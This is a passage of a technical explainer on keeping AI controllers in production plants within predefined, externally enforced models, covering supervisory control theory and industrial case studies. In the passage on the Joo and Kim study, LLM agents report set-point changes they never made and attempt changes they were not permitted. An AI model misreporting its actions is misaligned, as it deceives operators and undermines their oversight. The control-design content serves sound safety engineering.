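# Bounding AI decisions in production systems with predefined models

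## What it means to bound an AI controller by a model

A cyber-physical production system is a production plant in which networked software monitors and coordinates the machines. Some of that software now includes artificial intelligence that suggests the next step, such as starting a machine, raising a temperature or rerouting a batch. Bounding such a component by a model means writing down in advance, in a form a computer can check, which steps the plant allows in which situation, and building the system so that every suggestion must pass this check before it reaches a machine.

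AI controllers need bounds because of a mismatch that *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes. Cyber-physical systems have to behave as deterministically as possible, within strictly enforced margins of error, whereas neural networks and many other AI techniques are based on statistics. A network that sets a valve once a second and is right 999 times in 1,000 will set it wrongly about 86 times a day.

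### The plant and where the AI sits in it

*Cyber-physical production systems* (Monostori, 2014) describes these plants as collections of autonomous, cooperating subsystems that connect with one another as the situation requires, from the single process up to the logistics network, but engineers still draw them in layers. Sensors and actuators form the bottom layer. Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, read the sensors and drive the actuators many times a second. Supervisory software shows operators the state of a line and lets them change set-points, the target values that the controllers hold. A manufacturing execution system releases jobs to machines and tracks them, and planning software at the top determines what the site will make and when. Safety controls operate independently of these layers. They monitor a few critical measurements and shut equipment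 down when one crosses its limit, whatever the layers command.

The layers differ in how long a decision may take. Cruz Salazar and Vogel-Heuser (2022), in *A CPPS-architecture and workflow for bringing agent-based technologies*, separate low-level control, which has real-time deadlines, from manufacturing execution and enterprise planning, which usually have none. This difference has so far shaped where AI is used. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, places predictive models in the operational layers and large language models typically on the business side. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, move language models closer to the process. Their language-model agents act as an operator in a simulated chemical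 plant, above eight automatic control loops and beneath 11 independent safety functions that the agents cannot bypass.

Anything that suggests actions in this way is a proposer, and three kinds are now in use or under study. A learned policy is typically a neural network, trained by trial and error in a simulator, that turns current readings directly into an action. An optimiser searches for the best plan under a stated objective. In the approach set out in *A Research Agenda for AI Planning* (2021), the optimiser takes a model of the plant and a set of optimisation criteria and produces a schedule that gives every process step a machine, a start time and an end time. *CAAI* (Fischbach, Strohschein and colleagues, 2020) presents an architecture that selects such algorithms automatically and sends new process parameters to the plant's controller. This design already required the software to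 adjust the plant only within set boundaries.

The newest kind of AI controller is the language-model agent, which reads alarms, trends and procedures and writes a command. It is useful for faults the designers did not list. It also makes errors that a numerical optimiser does not, such as sending a command to a pump that does not exist.

### Proposer, bounding model, enforcer, plant

The pattern for containing all three kinds is the same. The proposer suggests an action. A trusted program, the enforcer, compares the suggestion with the bounding model, the predefined description of what the plant allows, and only then does anything reach the plant. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, call this the bounded-proposer principle and write it as a loop:

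1. The plant is in some state *x*, and the proposer receives a description of it.
2. The proposer returns an action *a*.
3. The enforcer evaluates *a* in state *x* and accepts or refuses it.
4. An accepted action goes to the conventional controllers. After a refusal the proposer gets the reason and tries again.
5. When a fixed budget of attempts runs out, an engineered fallback takes control.

*From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a time limit to the same loop, so that the safety system takes over if no safe plan emerges in time. If *P*(*x*) is the set of actions that the bounding model permits in state *x*, the whole rule is to execute an action *a* only if *a* ∈ *P*(*x*).

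The rule does not depend on how the proposer arrived at its suggestion, so the bound still holds if an engineer retrains the network or a supplier changes it. The bound does require that the bounding model describe the plant correctly, that the enforcer receive the plant's true state, and that every command to the machines pass through the enforcer.

Where a rule is placed also determines whether it is enforced. *Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents* (Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lamp that must go off after ten hours. If the rule is only in the agent's prompt, the agent may or may not follow it, whereas an ordinary program that calls the agent can enforce the rule and ensure that the lamp goes off.

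A second language model is not a good substitute for a predefined model. Vyas and Mercangöz ran their agents through 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant when nobody intervened. With the smallest of their four language models and no validation, 13 scenarios still ended in a stop. Deterministic checks on each action cut that to seven, while a language model acting as judge raised it to 15. The judge did this harm only with the smallest model; the validated versions of the other three all ended with five to eight stops. But an enforcer is hard to certify if its value depends on which model does the judging.

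### The basic terms

Two small examples help define the terms. The first is a manufacturing cell in which machine 1 puts finished parts into a buffer that holds two parts, and machine 2 takes them out. The second is a tank with a controllable inlet valve and an outflow that depends on downstream demand.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the enforcer needs to know about the plant at a given moment | Machine 1 idle, machine 2 working, one part in the buffer |
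| Action | A command that a proposer can suggest | Open the tank's inlet valve to 40% |
| Controllable event | An event that the enforcer can prevent | Machine 1 starts |
| Uncontrollable event | An event that the enforcer cannot prevent | Machine 1 finishes its part, or breaks down |
| Permitted set | The actions that the bounding model allows in the current state | Both machines idle, one part in the buffer: start machine 1 or start machine 2 |
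| Envelope | The plant states within which the enforcer has to keep the system | Tank level between 1 and 4 metres |

The permitted set depends mainly on the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable events. Suppose the buffer is full and machine 1 is idle. Starting machine 1 does no immediate harm, but no command can control when it finishes or hold the finished part back. If machine 2 has not made room by then, there will be three parts for two places. The permitted set therefore has to exclude "start machine 1" several minutes before the buffer could overflow, even though a list of actions that are harmless in themselves would include it.

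People easily confuse the bounding model with the AI's own network or with the plant model inside an optimiser. The network's weights come from data and change with every retraining, whereas engineers write the bounding model beforehand, can read it, and keep it when they replace the network. An optimiser's plant model is more similar because it is also explicit, but the optimiser uses it to search for a good plan. If the enforcer relied on the same copy, a mistake that led to a bad plan would also let that plan pass the enforcer's check.

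The other is a digital twin, a running simulation of the plant that stays in step with live data. Vyas and colleagues describe an enforcer that copies the current state into a twin, simulates the proposed action, and accepts it only if the result meets criteria such as the time needed to reach a safe state. The criteria are the bound, and the twin predicts whether an action would meet them. This combination catches errors that a purely logical check misses, such as a temperature set-point that is within its numerical range but that the cooling system cannot reach because it is already at full capacity. It also takes much longer to compute than a logical check.

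### Four properties behind "predictable and traceable"

A buyer who asks for a predictable and traceable controller could mean any of four things. The controller *stays in bounds* if every action it executes is in the permitted set and the plant stays in its envelope. It *finishes the work* if it makes the batch or reaches the target. It *repeats its decisions* if the same state and inputs always lead to the same action. Its behavior is *reconstructable* if an investigator can later establish the proposer's suggestion, the enforcer's decision, and the readings behind that decision. A bounding model provides the first of these properties, but the other three need separate work.

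In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change set-points on a real air-handling plant in Korea that dries air for a test chamber. A fixed program checked each command for whether the agent was allowed to change that set-point in that run, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently intervened, and whether the change was within the limits for a single step and for cumulative change. Over 14 runs the agents sent 61 commands, and the program refused 25 of them. Fifteen named a set-point the agent wasn't allowed to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. No set-point changed by any other route, so every change stayed within bounds.

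The agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs, a good result but not a guarantee. Their reports were less reliable. In at least four runs, the agents reported set-point changes they never made. In one, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its responses described five changes, four of them with confirming readings. Doing nothing breaks no rule, so this did not trigger the safety layer. Joo and Kim checked the claims in each response against the prompt the agent had received and the outputs of the tools it had called, neither of which the agent had written. After their lighting experiments, Rinderle-Ma and colleagues advise against relying on agents for logging, even when the agents have logging tools.

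Sometimes the task cannot be completed within the bounds. In four *OperAItor* scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no feasible recovery among the single actions they evaluated. A better proposer would not have helped in these cases. Recovery, if possible, would require a wider set of actions or a combination of several.

A bounding model does not ensure repetition unless it permits only one action in each state. When both machines in the cell are idle and the buffer holds one part, the model permits either machine to start. A proposer that chooses between them at random stays within the bounds, but ten such choices in a shift allow 1,024 different sequences. Language models behave somewhat like this by design. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build randomness into them, so the same input need not produce the same response. The enforcer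 always gives the same verdict for a given state and proposal, but the plant's behaviour still varies. Where a process needs repetition, as when a regulator has approved one exact sequence, the engineer has to use a deterministic proposer of a fixed version or reduce the permitted set to a single action in each state, which amounts to ordinary automation.

### From interlocks to framed autonomy

Bounds that overrule the controller are much older than AI. A hard-wired interlock is a circuit that keeps a press from closing while its guard is open, no matter who or what gives the command. The programmable logic controller, which Monostori dates to 1968, let engineers write such logic as software, and write much more of it. With hundreds of rules, it became difficult to check by hand whether together they left a gap or blocked production altogether.

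In the 1980s, the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham formalized the problem mathematically. Their supervisory control theory describes the plant as a source of events, some controllable and some not, and uses that description and a specification to derive an enforcer that forbids as little as possible. The enforcer must also always leave some way to complete the work. The theory therefore already treated two of the four properties, staying in bounds and being able to finish, as distinct requirements.

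The current term for AI that operates within a bound is "framed autonomy". It comes from business process management, which deals with software that steers orders, invoices and cases through an organisation. In *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems*, a research manifesto, Dumas, Fournier and colleagues (2022) used it for proposed systems that choose their own steps within a "process frame". A frame can be tight, such as a Petri net (a diagram that prescribes which steps may follow which), or loose, such as a few rules about order and timing that leave everything else open. Dumas and colleagues note that framed autonomy resembles supervisory control.

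However, a frame contains more than a supervisor's specification does. Dumas and colleagues include goals, performance measures and soft constraints, which the system should respect but may trade against other aims. They also let the system revise its own frame. Designers limit these revisions through what Dumas and colleagues call meta-framing, which specifies the parts the system may change on its own. In their example, the system may accept temperature deviations of up to 10% but must notify a person of larger ones.

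*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a successor manifesto written with language-model agents in mind, separates the normative frame, which sets out what an agent must and must not do, from the operational frame, which prescribes the steps. It also distinguishes a one-off adaptation to an unforeseen problem from a lasting evolution of the process, and lists the governance of such changes among the unsolved problems. It leaves the implementation of a frame to the engineer. One of its open questions is how to reward agents for keeping to the frame, which would encourage compliance but not enforce it.

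Some tools treat the constraints in a frame as soft. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) defines framed autonomy as strict adherence to a predefined frame. Yet its planner, like the earlier tool FRAIM on which it builds, assigns a penalty to violating each constraint and looks for the continuation with the lowest total penalty, while also keeping the running time short. The recommended plan may therefore break a rule. That is often sensible for a hospital schedule or a purchase order, because real rules conflict and somebody can repair the consequences. But no penalty makes it acceptable for a press to close on a hand. A production system can therefore use only the hard constraints of a frame as its bounding model, enforced from outside the AI and open to change only by people.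 Soft constraints and goals belong with the proposer, as aims to pursue among the permitted actions.

The engineer first chooses which decisions the proposer may make and a kind of model that suits them. From that model, the engineer computes the permitted actions for discrete decisions, such as machine starts, and the permitted ranges for continuous ones, such as valve openings. The engineer then decides what happens to a forbidden proposal and adds a check that an approved command still suits the plant's state when it takes effect. The next step is to check the model against the real plant and make sure the enforcement withstands people who try to bypass it. Record-keeping comes last, but the engineer has to plan it from the start so that an assessor can judge which guarantees hold and what harm remains possible within the bounds.

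## Deciding what the AI may control and choosing the bounding model

The engineer first chooses a list of actions that the AI may propose. The engineer must then work out the states in which each action is safe, so a short list saves work at every later stage. But if the list is too short, the AI can't help when something unusual happens.

### Which actions to hand over

In a factory, the usual candidates for AI control are dispatching the next job to a machine, moving a set-point, and choosing one of several prepared recovery sequences after a fault. An action is a good candidate if a poor choice wastes only time or energy, shows up quickly in the measurements, and leaves operators time to correct it.

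A task is also a better candidate for AI control if conventional control has already failed at it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the Japanese rubber maker ENEOS Materials left alone every control loop that already worked well. It looked for a process that still needed frequent action by operators and had a clear objective and useful data. It chose two valves on one distillation column.

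What the AI may control also depends on how long an action takes to play out. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and the equipment company Trane let a learned controller run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at two sites. The controller acted every five minutes and looked 15 minutes ahead. The team did not let it choose the order in which the chillers take turns, because that order changes only every few weeks. They also wrote fixed rules for the number of chillers running, because a chiller may not switch on or off more than once in two hours.

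The list of permitted actions should never include bypassing an interlock, changing an alarm or trip limit, recalibrating a sensor, editing the bounding model, or switching AI control back on after it has shut off. Each of these changes the checks, so approving one could let through any later proposal that the checks would otherwise have refused. In the cooling project, a person at Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could resume control.

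For a related reason, neither the AI nor the enforcer should be able to write to certified safety functions. Each of these functions has its own sensor, logic and valve or switch, and assessors certify it for a stated reliability. At safety integrity level 2 of the international standard IEC 61508, a function that acts only in emergencies must fail in fewer than one in 100 of them. That figure assumes a fixed design that is independent of whatever caused the emergency. If the AI or the enforcer could write to the function, one software error could both cause an emergency and disable the response. Sharing a sensor creates a similar problem, because a stuck level gauge would give both the enforcer and the emergency trip a false reading. The engineer should therefore design the safety functions as if there were no enforcer.

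### Typed commands, free text and generated code

A typed command has a fixed name and arguments with a fixed type and range. For the tank, it could be `set_inlet(percent)`, with values from 0 to 40 in steps of 5. An engineer can examine all nine possible commands. A command to a nonexistent pump fails before anyone has to judge whether the command is safe.

Many plants already have something close to the interface needed to limit what an AI controls. *A Research Agenda for AI Planning* describes "skills", machine functions that other software can call, for instance through the industrial communication standard OPC UA. The engineer can expose a few of these skills to the AI and withhold the rest.

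Luo and colleagues let their controller choose 12 settings, including a water temperature of 40 to 52°F for each of three chillers and the number of cooling towers, from one to three. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were around ten million combinations. The constraints on actions reduced these to about 100,000, which the controller could score within the minute it had for each decision.

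Free text provides no such list. An interpreter has to turn an instruction like "ease the inlet a little" into a typed command before the valve can move, so the check belongs on that command.

Generated code is harder to check in advance, because a program can loop, wait, and branch on readings that do not exist yet. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for deciding what an arbitrary program will do. An agent can still write code for its own analysis if the code can affect the plant only through typed commands and the enforcer checks each command when it arrives. The agent may also choose a recovery sequence by name, but the enforcer has to check each step as it comes due.

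### From a hazard to a formal rule

Safety studies describe hazards in words, which have to be translated into a formula for the enforcer. This translation resembles System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson for identifying the contexts in which a control action becomes unsafe. In a paint shop, for example, a spray booth coats parts with solvent-based paint and an oven cures them. An AI schedules the batches and can issue the command `load_oven`.

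1. **Hazard.** Solvent vapour builds up in the hot oven and ignites.
2. **Unsafe action in context.** Loading a batch is usually harmless. It becomes dangerous if the paint still holds too much solvent, if the exhaust fan moves too little air, or if the oven already holds as many batches as the fan can clear.
3. **State variables.** No sensor measures the solvent left in the paint, so the engineer uses the minutes since spraying stopped, *t*, as a stand-in. The other variables are the exhaust airflow *q* and the number of batches in the oven, *n*.
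4. **Formal rule.** Suppose the slowest paint in use needs 10 minutes to dry, and the fan can clear two batches at 2,000 cubic metres an hour. Then `load_oven` is in the permitted set only if *t* ≥ 10, *q* ≥ 2,000 and *n* ≤ 1.

Mistakes in step 3 are easy to miss. The value of *t* has to come from the booth's own controller, because otherwise the AI could grant itself permission by reporting that its batch is dry. The ten minutes also depend on the paint. If the purchasing department switches to a slower-drying product, the rule becomes wrong and no sensor will detect the error, so the engineer should write the assumption beside the rule.

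Leveson's method also covers actions that come too late or not at all, which a permission rule can do little about. If the fan fails with two batches inside, refusing an action will not help, and a certified safety function has to cut the burner.

Lists of constraints for real systems are long and awkward to write. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily say whether a given situation broke a constraint, but they found it very hard to list every constraint in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. One constraint capped a temperature using nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities. Some combinations of constraints left no permitted action.

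The team found more errors in their rules by comparing them with the actions of the existing controller, which had several times done things the rules forbade. They then worked with Trane to relax those rules. Operators of any plant with a log of normal operation can make the same comparison before connecting an AI. The comparison will only reveal rules that are too strict, because a log of safe operation can't show that a prohibition is missing.

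### Comparing the candidate models

The oven rule contains a clock, a measurement and a count. Models differ in which of these they can express. Proofs generally get harder as a model becomes more expressive, so the simplest model that can express the rule is a sensible starting point.

*Numerical limits* set a range, and perhaps a maximum step, for each command. They are easy to write and take almost no time to check, but they don't account for how the plant will respond. For example, a valve that never opens beyond 40% can still overfill a tank. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' controller could guarantee the constraints on actions, but the constraints on measurements held only if a learned prediction was right.

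*Finite automata* describe the plant as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. A program can visit every state and prove that a forbidden one is unreachable, or that the job can always finish. This becomes difficult for large plants because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and 20 have nearly 3.5 billion.

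*Petri nets* describe the same kind of behaviour with tokens that move between places, which suits parts, pallets and free slots. A buffer for 100 parts needs one place in the net but 101 states in an automaton. Engineers can also prove some properties without checking every state. In the two-machine cell, suppose machine 1 must take a "free space" token before it starts, and machine 2 returns one when it removes a part. Free spaces, parts in the buffer and parts still in machine 1 then always add up to two, so the buffer cannot overflow.

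*Timed automata* add clocks, which the condition *t* ≥ 10 requires. Tools such as UPPAAL can check them automatically, although each extra clock slows the check. The clocks in timed automata can restart but cannot pause. If paint stops drying whenever the booth's ventilation fails, the natural model would pause the clock, but no algorithm can settle every safety question about automata with pausing clocks. The engineer can avoid this problem by resetting *t* to zero after each failure. Some batches then wait longer than necessary, but the check remains automatic.

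A *workflow model*, such as a batch recipe, prescribes the steps and forbids everything else, while a *declarative model* lists prohibitions and allows everything else. Framed autonomy uses both kinds. The choice matters most when the engineer forgets something, because a step missing from a workflow halts production, whereas a missing prohibition lets a dangerous action through. Workflows take little extra work because factories already have them, but they become unwieldy when the order of work hardly matters, since even five independent tasks can be done in 120 different orders. Declarative rules handle such cases in a few lines, but because they allow so much, they are safer on top of a short list of typed commands.

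*Hybrid models* combine discrete modes with equations for how a level or temperature changes in each mode. An engineer can use one to prove that the level in the tank will stay below 4 metres after a valve command. Hybrid models also take the most work, because engineers have to measure the coefficients and put bounds on the disturbances. Exact answers are often impossible to compute, so tools overestimate the set of possible outcomes. This keeps the bounds safe but forbids some actions that would have been fine.

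| The hazard depends on | Suitable model | What the engineer can prove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commanded value alone | Numerical limits | Every command is in range | Very low |
| Which machine is in which state | Finite automaton | Forbidden states are unreachable, and the work can finish | Number of joint states |
| Counts of parts, pallets or free slots | Petri net | Totals stay within capacity | Training in the notation |
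| Waiting times and deadlines | Timed automaton | No action comes too early or too late | One clock per timer |
| A fixed order of steps | Workflow model | Every order can reach its end | Low where recipes exist, but every variant needs a branch |
| A few forbidden orders among many harmless ones | Declarative model | No executed sequence breaks a rule, and the rules do not contradict each other | Finding every prohibition |
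| Levels, temperatures or pressures that keep changing after the command | Hybrid model | The plant stays in its envelope for the modelled disturbances | Measurements and heavy computation |

Most plants need more than one of these kinds of model. The oven rule fits a timed automaton with a numerical threshold for the airflow, and the tank needs a hybrid model.

Planning languages already state the preconditions and effects of each action, but *A Research Agenda for AI Planning* judged the most common one, PDDL, not expressive enough for real production systems. It considered satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) much better suited to industry. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a formula of logic and arithmetic. An engineer can also use one to check whether a bounding model has any state in which the rules permit nothing. That check might have exposed the conflicts in the cooling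 project before the controller encountered them.

### A production workflow as the bound

*Towards trustworthy Cyber-physical Production Systems* (Beregi, Pedone and Preuveneers, 2021) presents the Manufacturing Agent Accountability Framework, which uses a factory's workflow as the bound. Each machine has a software agent that chooses its next task. The workflow for a product, such as a hammer, lists the mandatory steps, the optional extras and their order.

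A reasoning program applies rules to this workflow. An agent may start a task only if its machine can do it, the workflow includes it, all earlier tasks are complete and no mutually exclusive alternative has begun, as when polishing rules out varnishing. The program works out every task each agent may start before the agent chooses, whereas most access-control software approves or denies a single request.

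The framework has a second, numerical bound. It tracks the time, energy, money and material that an order consumes, and allows each agent a "confidence region" around the next prescribed step and its feasible alternatives. An accountability score between 0 and 1, updated after each order, widens or narrows this region. Beregi and colleagues use a paint job to explain why a resource budget is not enough. An agent that skipped the drying time would appear to have saved a resource, so a separate rule about task order has to make it wait.

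The framework was tested in a simulated tool factory with 30 machines, using different caps on agents' scores. Customer satisfaction peaked at a cap of 0.31 and dropped sharply when agents had much more freedom. When five agents deliberately started tasks out of order or used too many resources, the best cap fell to 0.22, and the framework reduced those agents' scores to zero.

Those values apply to one simulated factory, and the simulation measured satisfaction, not physical harm. The score is a reasonable way to decide how many optional extras an agent may add, such as an identification tag on a hammer. It should not affect a rule that prevents a hazard, such as waiting for paint to dry, because an agent's good record does not reduce the hazard.

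### Two valves at a Japanese chemical plant

ENEOS Materials' distillation column in Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust its two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers could not do both, especially when the weather changed.

The automation company Yokogawa trained a policy for the task on a simulator. Engineers compared its behaviour with past and live plant data, and for six months operators reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. The policy began setting the valves itself only after these checks. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it ran for 35 days in January and February of that year, when JSR still owned the plant, and that people basically only had to monitor it.

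Rules limited the AI's output. The existing control system kept its alarms and interlocks and continued to work with the emergency shutdown equipment. Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to normal control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that nervous operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

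The system is still in use. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after about a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control during that testing. In 2026, Control Global reported, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, that a manager at ENEOS Materials said the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. All this evidence comes from the supplier and its customer, and these accounts do not mention how often the limits stopped a command. They suggest that a tightly limited AI can run two valves for years, but they do not show how much the limits contributed.

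### Cooling Google's data centres

A data centre's cooling plant is a cyber-physical system with pumps, valves and set-points similar to those in a factory. Google's software at first only advised the operators, and Google (2016) reported up to 40% less energy used for cooling. Two years later, the software controlled the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that every five minutes the software read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and picked those that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

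Gamble and Gao do not list the settings that the AI controlled. Luo and colleagues, who used a similar algorithm, write that their later system for buildings added control of the number of chillers and pumps, so the data-centre version presumably left that to other controls.

The limits are better documented. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against constraints that the operators had defined. The local control system then acted as the enforcer, checking each instruction again against its own constraints before carrying it out. Google also accepted smaller savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used. If the AI broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the on-site rules at any time. Savings still grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months.

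It is unclear whether the system still runs. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, but Google's recent accounts of its data-centre efficiency in *Driving sustainable innovation for society* and *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) do not mention AI control of cooling. It is also uncertain whether the method was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source. The local check would have worked the same way in either case.

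Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such savings figures are not always comparable and may reveal little about what another operator could save. In the building tests, Luo and colleagues measured savings of 9% and 13% over three months, compared with a conventional controller that engineers had tuned beforehand.

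Those tests also showed that an optimiser tends to push the plant right up to a limit, as measured by the sensor named in the rule. In one case, the shared supply pipe had a limit of 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe's sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45°F without breaking any rule. But if the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2°F too warm while every check passed. So before writing a rule, the engineer has to subtract the sensor's possible error from the limit.

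## Computing the permitted actions for discrete decisions

In a plant with more than a few machines, nobody can write down the permitted set by hand for every state. For discrete decisions, such as which machine to start next, a computer can derive it from an engineer's descriptions of what the plant can do and what it is allowed to do. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham showed how to decide whether an enforcer, which they called a supervisor, exists for the two descriptions. Until then, designers often worked by trial and error and checked the result informally, according to Wonham, Cai and Rudie's history *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018).

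### The plant and the specification

The theory models the plant as an automaton. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) defines an automaton by five components: a finite set of states, a finite set of events, the transitions (which event leads from which state to which), one initial state, and a set of marker states. The plant should always be able to reach a marker state, such as one in which a batch is complete. Events take no time, and the model doesn't include how long the plant stays in a state.

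Each machine gets its own small automaton. A program then combines them into a joint automaton, in which each state lists the condition of every machine.

The specification can be as simple as a list of forbidden joint states, but if a rule depends on the past, the specification has to be an automaton of its own. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives the example of two machines that must be repaired in the order they broke down. The joint state "both down" does not show which machine failed first, so the specification has to record the order.

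A supervisor can disable a controllable event, but in the basic theory it cannot make one happen. This suits an AI proposer, because the AI chooses among the start events and the supervisor only disables some of them.

Some specifications are impossible to enforce. Let *L* be all the event sequences that the plant can generate and *K* the sequences that the engineer wants to allow. Let pre(*K*) be all the beginnings of sequences in *K*, including the complete ones, and let *U* be the set of uncontrollable events. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* controllable if

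pre(*K*)*U* ∩ *L* ⊆ pre(*K*).

The left side contains every allowed beginning followed by one uncontrollable event that the plant can generate at that point. The condition requires each of these sequences to be an allowed beginning too. Otherwise, the supervisor would have to prevent an event it cannot control.

### Removing states until nothing changes

When a specification is not controllable, the engineer wants the largest part of it that is. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, characterise this part as a fixed point: a set that an operation leaves unchanged. They start from the whole specification and apply the operation again and again. For finite automata this takes a finite number of rounds. In terms of joint states, the procedure is as follows:

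1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this until there are no more such states.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a marker state.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The permitted set in each remaining state consists of the controllable events that lead to another remaining state. If the procedure removes the initial state, no supervisor can meet the specification, and the engineer has to change the plant or the rules.

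Step 4 is necessary because step 2 may need repeating after step 3. A state that seemed harmless may have an uncontrollable event leading to a dead end found in step 3. For a plant with *m* states and a specification with *n*, Ramadge and Wonham give an upper limit of *mn* rounds.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ramadge and Wonham start from a plant that can always finish its work when unsupervised. They prove that a supervisor can restrict the plant's completed sequences to exactly those in *K*, while always leaving it able to finish, if and only if *K* meets two conditions. *K* must be controllable, and it must contain every prefix of its sequences that already counts as completed work in the plant. The second condition is needed because a supervisor can only disable events and can't make a completed sequence count as incomplete.

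The procedure computes a supervisor with three guarantees about the model. Every sequence of events obeys the specification, regardless of the order in which uncontrollable events arrive. The supervisor is nonblocking, meaning that at least one path leads to a marker state from every state the plant can reach. It is also maximally permissive, meaning that every other supervisor with the first two properties forbids at least as much.

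In this theory, a single most permissive supervisor exists because the union of two controllable sets of sequences is also controllable. If two safe supervisors allow different sequences, the engineer can always allow both sets rather than choose between them.

Ramadge and Wonham note that that argument can fail when messages arrive late or several events happen at once. It can also fail when the supervisor doesn't observe every event. Two histories that call for different decisions may then look identical, so the supervisor has to choose a decision that is safe for both. There may be several ways to do this, none of which allows everything the others allow.

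The guarantees also don't cover events that the model leaves out. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-machine cell in which the buffer overflows if an unload command fails and the part stays where it is.

### The two-machine cell

In the two-machine cell, each machine is idle or working, and the buffer between them holds zero, one or two parts, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states, excluding overflow. Only the machine starts are controllable. In the marker state, both machines are idle and the buffer is empty.

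Step 1 removes the overflow states. Step 2 removes the states from which an uncontrollable event leads to an overflow. There are two, both with the buffer full and machine 1 working. Machine 2 is idle in one and working in the other. The only way to enter either of them from the ten remaining states is to start machine 1 while the buffer is full, which the supervisor can prevent, so step 2 removes no more states. Step 3 removes none, because machine 2 can always empty the buffer once machine 1 has stopped. The table shows which machines may be started in each of the ten remaining states.

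| Parts in buffer | Both idle | Only machine 2 working | Only machine 1 working | Both working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start 1 | Start 1 | Wait | Wait |
| 1 | Start 1 or start 2 | Start 1 | Start 2 | Wait |
| 2 | Start 2 | Wait | Removed | Removed |

An enforcer that checked only the next state would get the bottom row wrong. When the buffer is full, it would let machine 1 start, because starting the machine does not itself overflow the buffer, but it could not then stop the third part from arriving.

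Checking two steps ahead would catch this case, but another plant might need three steps or 30. The procedure doesn't need a preset number of steps, because step 2 works backwards from the forbidden states until it finds no further dangerous states.

The table also yields a short rule. In the two removed states, the part in machine 1 and the parts in the buffer add up to three. In the ten remaining states, the sum is never more than two. The supervisor can therefore enforce

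parts in machine 1 + parts in buffer ≤ 2.

Starting machine 1 raises this sum by one. When machine 1 finishes, a part moves from the machine to the buffer, and the sum stays the same. Starting machine 2 lowers the sum by one. Only starting machine 1 can therefore break the rule, and the supervisor controls that event. The original rule, which covered only the buffer, could be broken by an event the supervisor does not control.

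With a single feeding machine, the rule reduces to starting machine 1 only if the buffer has a free place. The sum matters more when several machines feed the same buffer, as in a factory that Ramadge and Wonham describe. If two feeding machines are idle and one place is free, the simpler rule would let both start, because the place is still free after the first machine starts. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor subtracts the number of working feeding machines from the number of empty places and prevents either machine from starting when the result is zero.

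The supervisor is "maximally permissive" only relative to the model. An operator may know that machine 2 always takes its next part within seconds, while machine 1 needs several minutes per part. Starting machine 1 with a full buffer would then be safe. But the automaton contains no durations, so the supervisor has to block the start in case machine 1 finishes first. Wonham and colleagues describe a timed version of the theory, in which each clock tick is an event and the supervisor can force certain actions before the next tick. An engineer could use it to permit more starts, but the guarantee would depend on the measured times being right.

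### Two robots and a deadlock

A plant can satisfy every safety rule and still halt. Suppose two jobs share robots A and B. Job 1 takes A and then B, while job 2 takes B and then A. Once a job has both robots, it does its work, releases them together and can start again. The only safety rule is that a robot never serves two jobs at once.

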